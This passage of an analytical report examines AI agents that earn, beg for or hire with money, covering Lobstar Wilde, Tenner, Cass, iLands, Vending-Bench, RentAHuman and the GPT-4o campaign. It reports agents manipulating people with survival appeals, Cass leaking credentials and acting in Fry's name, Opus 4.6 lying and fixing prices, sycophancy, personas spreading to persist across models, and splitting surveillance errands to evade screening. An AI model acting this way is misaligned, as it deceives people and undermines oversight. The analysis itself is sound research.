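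Strangers soon created a crypto token in the agent's name, gave its wallet 5% of the supply, and arranged for the wallet to collect a fee on every trade. People began begging the agent for money on Twitter. It made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sending it to a beggar and mocking that person in public.

Then the agent's session crashed, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent could read its old conversations, so it picked up the habit again, but it had lost track of the tokens already in its wallet. A user asked for about $320, saying that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, then checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed they all came from the new purchase. It sent him all of them, worth about $450,000 on paper. According to SolanaFloor, he sold them all within fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably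 because there weren't enough buyers for such a large sale.

The agent therefore sent only about $300 because of the sad story, and the rest because of a bookkeeping error. It may not have been persuaded to send even the $300, since it gave money to beggars for amusement and may not have believed the story about the uncle. But the user did get money from an AI by sending it a message, and nobody else had to agree. Pash found out when people started tagging him. Anyone asked to approve the payment would probably have noticed that it was 1,500 times too big.

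Later that day the agent hired people. It paid a man in Washington to spend half an hour at the Lincoln Memorial without a phone, and a man in Utah to walk towards a mountain until he was climbing it. It paid a woman in Málaga to go up to someone on a beach and ask what they were waiting for. Each got $500. Three others sent in faked evidence, made with AI-generated images and search results, and the agent refused to pay them. By the end of the weekend its wallet held over $300,000, enough for another 600 errands at that price.

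An agent can use money to hire human intermediaries as well as to replace them, and marketplaces where software hires people make hiring easier. The people in Washington, Málaga and Utah didn't need to like the agent or believe in a cause to run its errands. But those errands were harmless, so we can't tell much from them about how many people would have refused a harmful one.

Lobstar Wilde also had to please people, even though it had money. Like the Spore.fun agents, it depended for income on a token whose value depended on attention. According to pashpashpash, the mistaken transfer raised that income, because every insult set off more trading and every trade generated a fee, and within an hour the token was worth more than before. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Whether or not it was one, selecting agents for this kind of income would select for showmanship.

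### Tenner

The opposite case is an agent that called itself Tenner. In August 2026 its operator gave it a rented server, a limited budget for running the model, a wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to turn that into $10. The rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents, getting around identity checks, or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published two emails from the agent, which described itself as an autonomous copy of Claude, Anthropic's model. Tenner reported no earnings in either, and the first lists what stopped it:

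| Obstacle | Where Tenner met it |
| --- | --- |
| Captchas, the puzzles meant to keep programs out | Four Mastodon servers, Substack, most servers of the discussion network Lemmy, and two services that provide web addresses |
| A suspicious network address | GitHub refused it, and Hacker News let it register but hid its posts |
| A new account | One Lemmy server deleted a post because the account was under seven days old |
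| Slow payment | Stripe, PayPal, Gumroad, Upwork and Fiverr would all have paid out too late |
| Too little memory | Reddit's sign-up page needed a full browser, which did not fit on the server |

In twenty hours, no site turned Tenner away for failing an identity check, because something else always stopped it first. An ownership ban relies on banks and marketplaces checking who their customers are, but the barriers that stopped Tenner were defences against spam, and most of them only slow an agent down. Given a month, Tenner could have waited for its accounts to age and for PayPal to pay, and a bigger server would have solved its problem with Reddit.

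Lack of money was a separate obstacle. Tenner found a market where AI agents do paid tasks, which accepted a cryptocurrency key generated thirty seconds earlier without requiring identification. But the advertised rewards were about twice what buyers had set aside, and the only task that would pay in time required a stake of $13.27 for a pot of $10.50. An agent with $4.75 couldn't have entered even if the odds had been good. Lobstar Wilde could have, and it also had accounts that Pash had opened for it. Money and the help of a willing human each explain part of the difference between the two agents' results, but these cases don't show how much each contributed.

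Tenner's most interesting complaint is that honesty did not help it. It announced that it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, but the sites' defences treated it like a program that kept quiet. One reader of Schneier's blog wrote that this teaches AI that honesty is "systematically penalized". That goes a little further than Tenner's account, in which automatic filters did not reward honesty. A penalty does appear when people set the rules. Tenner's second email reports a survey of Lemmy servers. Of the 257 that required an application to join, eight had put traps for AI in the form. One asked bots to type the answer to 24 + 24, and another hid an instruction in invisible characters and stated that it would reject AI-written applications. An agent willing to pass as human would have had more places to look for money.

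Agents would face this pressure towards concealment with or without a ban, since rich agents also have to sign up for things. The pressure is greater for an agent that can't pay someone to sign up on its behalf.

Tenner may not have done all this alone. When a commenter suggested that such emails might come from a person pretending to be an AI, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both messages read like AI writing. In any case, the operator had chosen the deadline, the target and the rules.

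### Cass and Kudzu

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave their agent, Cass, fewer restrictions. Cass had email, social media and a payment card, and about two weeks to use them, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026). When asked to report a pothole in Greenwich, it filed a complaint, then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. When asked to buy fifty paperclips, it ran up more than $100 in AI charges without getting past the anti-bot checks.

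Cass also designed a novelty mug and opened an online shop for it. The team then said they would switch Cass off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by nine the next morning. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor, mentioning the deadline and the threat, pitched the mug to the Science Museum, and sent many other messages and posts, but nobody bought a mug. A commenter on Schneier's blog puts the number of recipients at about 200.

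After the threat, Cass went from selling a mug to asking for money to survive, though no one had selected for appeals to pity. A model trained on human writing has already learned that a deadline and a looming death may move people, so if such appeals worked, an agent that needed money would not have to evolve the skill from nothing. In this case the appeals all failed, even with a journalist who might have got a story out of it.

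Cass was easier to persuade than its customers. Fry joined a group chat from another phone as "George", and the team had told Cass not to share anything sensitive with George. George told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass gave him its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. Anyone who can deceive an agent that owns assets outright can take those assets. If the agent has to ask a human for them, the fraudster's deception has to get past the human too. How much safer that is depends on whether the human checks the request or simply trusts the agent.

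An agent called Kudzu earned nothing, with no threat involved. Its creator had told it to earn money and spent $147.17 on computing. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes the long email Kudzu then sent to the news site 404 Media, offering its failure as a story. Kudzu wrote that six markets had priced its labour at zero because better-known software already did the same things for free. That may be the simplest reason why agents turn from selling to begging. A capable model is cheap to rent, so a stranger has little reason to buy ordinary work from one particular agent. The agent can still offer a story about itself, which a chatbot can't.

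### The iLands emails

A company called iLands has tried this on a much larger scale. Its users create agents with names, faces and personalities, and each agent has a budget of "tokens" that it uses up by thinking and acting. The founder, Kaixin Tang, said in a statement posted by the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) that a thousand tokens stand for about a dollar of computing, that new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000, and that the average agent spends about 230 a day.

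In September their emails reached many journalists and academics. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen in six weeks. One came from an agent called Yun, which had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. Its paid listing had attracted no orders in 26 days, and it described looking for work as "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture showed what looked like a child of about twelve. Smith, in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), reports getting over a dozen pitches in three days, most asking for around $25. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes others that offered to check facts, describe surveillance footage, or explain for a fee what an AI agent is.

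The agents targeted people who study AI. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies the moral status of AI, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all opened with a reference to his research, and most asked for money in some form. Cameron Berg, an alignment researcher, received one suggesting that his own field had yet to settle whether a welfare researcher would pay an agent for honest work. Berg called it the first manipulative email he had received from an AI. According to Tangermann, Tang replied that neither iLands nor any human had specified whom the message should target or how to frame it. If that is true, the agents inferred on their own that people who study AI suffering are more likely than most to pay to relieve it.

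The emails also overstated the danger. According to Tang, an agent whose balance reaches zero enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. Of more than 27,000 agents, 173 were in that state. It is unclear whether Yun could have known this, but the reader of the email could not have. The company chose the words "metabolism" and "Deep Rest" and allowed the child's face, so it bears a good share of the responsibility for any manipulation.

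Asking for money worked on a few people. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, posted an email from an agent called Pip that gave its age as about twelve days, and more than a million people saw the post. One of them, the podcaster Bronsdon (2026), describes paying an agent in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*. In December, the Dublin journalist Laoise Neylon (2026) complained in *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks* that the agents had also lectured her on ethics, but she still hoped they would survive.

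These sums are tiny, but so are an agent's costs. At 230 tokens a day, an agent uses about 23 cents of computing, so one gift of $20 pays for 87 days. If it can send ten emails a day within that budget, it needs only one recipient in 870 to give $20. As discussed earlier, the outcome of a ban depends on whether an agent can cover its upkeep through persuasion alone, and a single cheap agent may well be able to.

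Together, however, the agents would use about $17,800 of computing a day, based on the September rate and the 77,508 active agents iLands counted on its home page on 23 October. The page also features agents that have earned money. The five amounts it lists, from $20 for a game adventure to $105 for a contract to improve a business's visibility online, total $275, though there may be other earnings it doesn't list. But Tang has said that iLands covers much of the cost, so for now the agents depend mainly on the company and only marginally on the strangers they write to.

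Begging also gets harder as more agents do it. Sebo would have had to pay $800 in a week to give $20 to each of his 40 correspondents, and by then the emails were no longer a novelty. The worked example at the start assumed that persuaders grow at a fixed rate, but this suggests that the rate would fall as their numbers rose. If a ban turned many traders into beggars, competition among them would therefore limit their success. It would also give better persuaders a larger advantage, since an agent that patiently befriends one person for months doesn't have to compete with a crowd of emailed requests.

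The human safeguards worked fairly well here. The recipients refused, compared notes and complained in public, and within days iLands had added an unsubscribe link and promised limits on repeated contact. The recipients could respond this way because the agents disclosed, often in the subject line, that they were AI. If the agents had posed as struggling freelancers, Sebo might have taken their emails for 40 unrelated requests.

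### Is profit any cleaner?

Agents that ask for help could be worse than agents that trade only because they are poor and under pressure. A fairer test of trading would give every agent the same money and a real chance to earn more. Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, comes close to this. A model starts with $500, needs no charity or patron, and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end.

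Andon Labs (2026), in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*, reported in February that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had set a record, finishing with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 achieved this partly through dishonesty. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and it falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version of the test with several competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices and sold stock at a steep markup to one that had run short.

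Nobody had told the model to lie, but its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, which is much stronger than asking it to run a profitable business. The model also showed signs of having detected that it was in a simulation, where a cheated customer loses nothing. It might behave better with real people, or it might behave the same way whenever it classifies the other party as simulated.

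The result still counts against the idea that trading is the honest alternative to persuasion. Negotiating with a supplier and talking a rival into a cartel are both persuasion. The pump-and-dump schemes in Byrd's trading experiments also count against this idea. If developers compete on scores like these, they will tend to keep models that bargain ruthlessly, and part of that skill is telling people false things.

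How strongly such selection would favour lying depends on how much money lying brings in. Keeping back a refund of a few dollars explains almost none of a $2,500 lead, while price-fixing and cheaper supplies could explain more. A vending agent can also earn money honestly by managing its stock well. An agent that lives on donations has no equivalent, because everything it earns depends on what someone feels or believes about it. This difference between the two routes is one of degree, and Vending-Bench can't measure it because every model in the test has a bank account. A more direct test would be to run the same model with and without its own account and count the lies in each case.

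### Nothing was bred

Lobstar Wilde, Tenner, Cass and Kudzu were single agents with no descendants. Their operators ran them for between a day and a few weeks to see what would happen, and mostly wrote about it because it was strange. Agents with wallets that did nothing unusual would not have made the news. The operators had also told most of these agents to raise money, so their requests for money are weak evidence about what an agent would do with some other job.

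Even iLands, with its tens of thousands of agents, applies little selection of the kind Hendrycks describes. Only 173 agents in 27,000 have run out of tokens, and even those can come back, so being liked makes little difference to how long an agent lasts.

A trait can also spread in other ways. Tenner published a machine-readable list of every site it had tried and what had blocked it, so the next agent can start where Tenner left off. iLands features twenty agents on its home page, including Pip, for the email that won a commission, and Zack Addy, whose letter to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord preceded the earliest dollar earnings in the company's records. Zack has since co-founded a guild for agents looking for work. A user designing a new agent can see from the home page which approach got noticed. The page also features Rob, a songwriter that waits for customers instead of sending cold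 emails, but it reports no sales for Rob.

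## RentAHuman, a market where software hires people

The iLands agents had to ask strangers for money, but an agent that already has money can hire strangers instead. Since 1 February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has offered a way to do this. A program can search the site's directory of people, offer one of them a task, and pay when it is done. These workers are paid intermediaries. The job offers are public, so researchers have been able to count what posters ask workers to do.

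### How an agent hires someone

Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes the process. A developer first connects an agent to the site. One way is the site's API, a set of commands that other programs can send over the internet. The other is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving language models access to outside tools. Then:

1. The agent searches the profiles by location and hourly rate.
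2. It messages one person directly, or posts a task (a "bounty") and lets people apply.
3. Someone takes the job, and the site holds the payment in escrow, out of both sides' reach, while the work is under way.
4. The worker does the task and uploads proof, usually a photo with a time or place attached.
5. The agent checks the proof and releases the money.

A person can also do all of this through the website. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, lets customers choose a worker themselves or have their "AI agent make the match". Most early tasks were small. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes one that paid $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, and another in which an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring beer when supplies ran low.

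### Sign-ups and finished jobs

The number of workers grew much faster than the amount of work. Within days of the launch, the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported more than 40,000 people and 46 agents on RentAHuman. Becher gives over 590,000 workers in March, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary, gives 776,000 in July. The home page advertises "787k+" profiles, only slightly more.

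Many of those profiles may not belong to separate people. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by the software company Artificial Studio, summarises an investigation of the site by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. A researcher, Christopher Helm, discovered that anyone could download the site's internal data without a password. Of the 500,000 profiles he downloaded in February, more than 400,000 were duplicates. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* describes a misconfigured database that exposed 187,714 email addresses in March. If that was the whole user list, the site had about three profiles for every address.

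The number of finished jobs is in dispute. Patricia Tani, one of the two founders, said in March that people had completed more than 5,500. Helm found a zero under "Total Bookings" on every profile. Both could be true, since Helm's data was older and the column might have left out people hired through bounties, but no public record confirms Tani's figure, and the home page gives no count of completed work.

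The reported revenue doesn't show that people were hired either. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the startup investor's profile of the company, lists a team of three and repeats the other founder's claim of $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. The site charges workers $9.99 a month for a verified account, so about 2,000 workers paying that fee could account for all the revenue, even if none of them were hired. The company now describes work for AI and robotics firms, such as recording household chores as training data, and an experiment with a laundromat managed by an AI.

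### What the listings asked for

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. One listing can seek hundreds of workers, and together the 303 sought 12,049, exactly the number of bounties the home page claimed that day. Press reports of 11,000 jobs were therefore probably also counting places for workers rather than listings. The study gives two inconsistent figures for the share of places filled, both below 3%. Posters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those recorded no worker.

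Both researchers independently labelled every listing, first as relevant to security or not and then by type of abuse. They disagreed on the first question for 24 listings. Their agreement score was 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When discussion didn't resolve a disagreement, they counted the listing as harmless.

| Type of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker |
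| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening online or financial accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person in interviews or at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Gathering or checking information about places and people | 12 | $10 |
| Following or promoting social media accounts in bulk | 5 | $1 |
| Helping to get past login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Signing up to financial platforms for referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

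Across all listings, abusive or not, the median offer was $25 per worker.

These categories add up to 35, but the study counts 51 abusive listings when it tests screening rules, so the abusive share could be anywhere from about 11% to 17%. The study also applies some labels loosely. Seven of the twelve listings labeled as information gathering asked workers to phone a public library, and another labeled listing asked someone to meet a man in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. There is also no sign that a marketplace built for agents attracts more abuse than one built for people. Mehta and Deshkumar cite older research that put abusive jobs at about 30% on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelancing site.

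### Did an AI post them?

Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, meaning the API or MCP. RentAHuman's server records the channel, so a poster can't easily fake it. But the channel doesn't show whether a person or an AI decided to post. Someone with an API key can write a short script that posts a hundred listings, and someone using a chatbot connected through MCP may read and approve each one. An AI agent can also post through a web browser, which makes its listing look like a person's. So software posted at least 32.7% of the listings, but the share posted by autonomous AI could be higher or lower.

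Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, one of them "Claude". Other listings told workers to send their results to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so the results would never have left the worker's machine. A person proofreading the listing would probably have caught that. This suggests that software wrote and posted the listings, but a fraudster's script would leave the same traces as an agent pursuing its own plan.

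The most famous case of an AI employer on the site also looks doubtful. *Die Zeit* spoke to three people who had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them. According to Artificial Studio, all three had approached the bot first and made their deals on the social network X. When the newspaper wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, replies took more than a week, which suggested that a person was writing them. The abuse in these listings is therefore better evidence of how people will use such a market than of how AI agents would use it.

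### The proof workers must give

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Two people coded each listing and a third settled disagreements. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779 listings.

| What the listing required | Share of the 779 listings |
| --- | --- |
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
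| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| A photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of the worker's identity | 30.9% |
| Use of the worker's own online account | 24.4% |
| Repeated work or checks | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

The audit covers what posters demanded, and it can't show what workers actually sent. Posters had already cancelled 531 of the 981 listings.

The argument for relying on intermediaries depends on the intermediary being visible, and on this site the worker is. Nearly a third of the listings required workers to identify themselves to the poster, but workers learned very little about the poster. In February the site labelled 300 of 303 posters "human", including every one that used the API or MCP. By May, 72 of the 779 listings carried a label naming an agent or bot, but users or the platform supply these labels and nobody verifies them.

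Of those 72 listings, 75.0% required physical action, proof of location or repeated monitoring, compared with 55.3% of the human-labelled ones. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data, and so treats the difference as a hypothesis. The 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and the gap shrinks a lot when the research fieldwork category is excluded.

All this proof could help an investigator if the site keeps it. A named worker's dated photo is a record of the task, and a devoted friend of the AI who did the same favour unpaid would have no reason to create one.

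### What a worker knows

When an agent splits a job into harmless errands, the workers it pays don't know what they are contributing to. JURIST gives the example of a client who tells an agent to find out everything about someone's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when the person leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is parked outside a house at night. None of the workers has to follow anyone, and only the agent and its client see all the reports together.

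People have always been able to split a job in this way, but each extra helper used to take time to find and brief. An agent can write hundreds of such listings in a few minutes. Each extra helper is also another person who might talk. Suppose that one worker who knew the whole plan would report it with a probability of 30%. If ten workers each see a tenth of it and each reports with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%. Splitting the job reduces the chance of a report only if each worker's probability is below about 3.5%. These rates are invented, and even people who know everything often stay silent. A report from one of the ten would also be less useful, because "someone paid me to look at a parked car" gives the police little to act on.

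One worker did refuse once he understood the job. In *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, Wilkins recounts how the *Wired* journalist Reece Rogers listed his time at $20 an hour, then at $5, and received no offers. He then accepted $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, but dropped the errand when he found out it was publicity for an AI startup. The agent sent him ten messages in under a day and then began writing to his work email. Much as the argument for intermediaries predicts, Rogers refused and then told the public, but he was a reporter looking for a story.

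Other people applied for jobs that should have worried them. A listing for bulk email accounts drew 87 applications, the request for help with login codes drew 79, and one for posing as another person at work drew 72. Some of these applicants may have been duplicates or bots, and an application doesn't show that someone would do the job. Still, with that many applicants for a few places, a poster can ignore the people who refuse and hire someone else.

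### The marketplace as chokepoint

RentAHuman is much better placed than any worker to notice a plan split among several workers, because it has every listing, the account behind it, the payment and the proof. It can also screen its users. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer in Iran, learned while registering that bounties were not available in that country. The filter was crude, and the commentator argues that such filters block more people than sanctions law requires. Older task markets also claim the power to restrict content. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, forbids illegal, harmful and fraudulent uses.

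Simple screening would have caught many problem listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules to detect things like requests to create accounts, contact outside the site, or many openings at low pay. Applied to the 303 listings, the rules flagged 52 (17.2%), with one false positive. The site seems to have had no such screening in February, when a request for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for its full run. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after studying these, and a careful poster could reword a request or split it up.

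The rules also apply to each listing separately, so they don't stop the agent tracking someone's routine. None of its three errands involves an account, a password or a mass campaign. To catch it, the site would have to compare listings and notice that several concern the same person or come from the same payer. The agent could respond by using several accounts, but if the site checked the identity of each account's payer, every new account would require another cooperative human. Checking payers would therefore do more to hinder this kind of plan than the verification RentAHuman sells to workers.

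A marketplace has weaker reasons to refuse a job than a worker who fears prison, since it takes a cut of every payout. Mehta and Deshkumar found the site's "certified" badge on several of the problematic listings. RentAHuman is also a three-person company that left its database open, so it may not be able to check listings thoroughly. A legislature could give marketplaces a stronger reason to refuse by making them liable for listings they failed to screen. Ohio's H.B. 469 puts responsibility on owners, users and developers, so a victim there would first have to find out whose agent posted the job, probably from the marketplace's records.

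An agent that RentAHuman turned away would have few similar sites to try. In May, YeckehZaare found one listing on a rival called Human Pages and none on another, GoHireHumans. By August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. But the agent could still try ordinary freelancing sites, or social media, where Memeothy made its deals. If the agent spread a plan across several sites, no site's operators would see the whole plan.

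### Hiring takes money

At the median price, ten errands cost $250. Lobstar Wilde could pay strangers $500 each, while Tenner's $4.75 would have covered only the cheapest tasks. Agents need money to pay people, so an ownership ban that kept them from controlling money would also restrict paid recruitment. Payment on RentAHuman has moved towards channels that such a ban could reach. At launch, workers had to supply a cryptocurrency wallet, according to ForkLog, but by July JURIST's commentator found that the site settled payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers. An agent using those needs a person or company whose name is on the account.

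An agent without money could still get some work done by promising to pay. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application and never paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because so many "completed" listings have no recorded worker. The trick works better for tasks that take a minute than for those a sensible person would do only after being hired.

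The more serious way around a ban is for an agent to persuade one person to fund it, then use the money to pay many workers. A sponsor who lets an agent use a card with a $250 limit has funded ten errands, and the ten workers never need to hear the appeal that persuaded the sponsor. The sponsor and the workers might not know what the errands are for. If a ban leaves agents with no other source of funds, persuading a sponsor becomes more valuable, which lends some support to the claim that bans favour persuasive AI. But the sponsor receives a card statement and can cancel the card, and the marketplace has a record of every task.

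An agent that gets people to help for free needs no card or escrow account, and no marketplace operator sees what it asks for, so a ban on AI property would affect it least. The people who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o available were unpaid.

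## GPT-4o and the users who campaigned for it

GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. It owned no assets. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, unpaid users protested, and OpenAI brought it back within a week. Six months later, OpenAI removed it again and ignored the protests.

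### The updates of spring 2025

OpenAI changed GPT-4o many times after its release and tended to keep the changes that users liked. In August 2024 it released an update that it said users "tend to prefer", but admitted in its *Model Release Notes* that it could not yet explain exactly how the responses differed. On 27 March 2025 it released another, which it described as more intuitive, creative and collaborative.

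OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 led the model to praise users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

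A few expert testers had told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and released it, then began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

This was selection as defined at the start, since OpenAI had two versions and kept the one people approved of. OpenAI selected for approval of the answers, which is not the same as an ability to recruit.

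### Personas that users believed they had awakened

In the same spring, people began to write on Reddit that their ChatGPT had woken up. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what was going on. Lopez did this by hand, to rule out sabotage by an AI assistant. The typical case had five stages, though the order and timing varied a lot:

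1. In April, a user reports that a persona has "awakened" in conversation, usually with GPT-4o.
2. In May, the user and the persona introduce themselves online as a pair, or "dyad", often with a long manifesto by the persona. The account's earlier interests fade out.
3. In June, the pair start a project.
4. By July, the AI is writing almost everything the account posts. Much of it is conversation with other personas about "the Spiral", a quasi-religious symbol of AI unity and self-awareness.
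5. In August, many users lose interest. Some had done so earlier, most often because the AI told them too blatant a lie.

Some pairs spread "seeds", prompts written to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. Others made "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to restart it later, on another company's model if necessary. Some set up forums or published manifestos, many of them meant to end up in the training data of future models. Others argued for AI rights. Lopez was most comfortable with this last group because its personas were mostly honest and were using a legitimate way to improve their situation.

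These users were persuaded intermediaries. They opened accounts, stored files and recruited other people for a persona that could not have paid them.

Nobody can tell from this study how common such cases were, because Lopez had no defined list of accounts from which to draw them. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, according to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), so a thousand such accounts would be one user in 700,000. The study also leaves out people who talked to a persona but never posted about it. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as strong predictors, but without a comparison group it's hard to know how well they predict such cases.

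The cause is uncertain too. Lopez blames the 27 March update, because cases surged at the start of April, before ChatGPT could remember past chats and before the 25 April update, the only one OpenAI has called sycophantic. But GPT-4o also gained its popular image generator in March, which once brought ChatGPT a million new users in an hour, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位). A rush of new users could have produced more cases even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

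Lopez writes that many cases are "rather benign" but that most seem parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforces the user's false beliefs. Lopez tried to write that most cases were harmless but "couldn't honestly say that". A reader objected that people who think they are helping a sentient being in trouble are misguided altruists, not hosts to a parasite. Lopez answered that the host's motives make no difference, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy too. The reader's description is kinder to the users but hardly more reassuring about recruitment, because an AI that can get help by appealing to altruism doesn't need to make anyone delusional.

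### Removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several older models from ChatGPT. Existing GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5, according to the company notice Willison quotes. OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a single system that chose a model automatically. During the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

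Users filled a question-and-answer session on Reddit with complaints. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told them that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it. On 12 August Altman announced that all paying users had it back, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers had been cancelling their subscriptions.

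Lopez first thought GPT-4o had found such a successful tactic by luck, but later became less sure, and added that future models will learn that it works. That prediction is reasonable, since companies train models on internet text, which includes many accounts of the protest. The suspicion that GPT-4o helped cause the protest is much weaker, because the users' own reasons are enough to explain the protest.

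### What the campaigners said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that only 381 accounts made with the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment, including 6% that described both.

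Lai also looked at what turned private complaints into a protest. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% demanded rights or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai interprets this to mean that the people who began to talk about rights were those who felt OpenAI had forced the change on them, though posts like these can't prove causation.

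Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these posts, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
| --- | --- |
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality | 30.6% |
| Users' rights | 29.2% |
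| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public benefit and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, classified the posts. Wu has so far tested the reliability of its classification of reasons on 200 posts, with one human coder, but not its classification of demands, so these shares are approximate.

Many of the campaigners sound like dissatisfied customers. In 46% of the posts that made demands, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, and in 42% they wanted continued access to the model. These may not be their real motives, since someone who misses a companion may write about consumer rights because it sounds more respectable. Both studies also cover only people who chose to use the hashtag, and in Wu's data the average account used it ten times.

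Few campaigners looked for a substitute, and only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Lai attributes this to how people thought of their companions, quoting a user who wrote of one, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The people who made spores, by contrast, believed that a persona could move to another model. OpenAI could end Rui by retiring GPT-4o, but a persona whose user is willing to restart it elsewhere can outlast any one company's decision to retire a model.

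### The retirement of 2026

OpenAI kept control of GPT-4o after bringing it back. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a model other than the one the user had picked. In November seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

On 29 January 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The main reasons OpenAI (2026) gave were that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits, and it gave users only fifteen days' notice.

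The organisers of a petition disputed the 0.1% figure, pointing out that ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not select GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it, which is a fairer figure but still a small minority.

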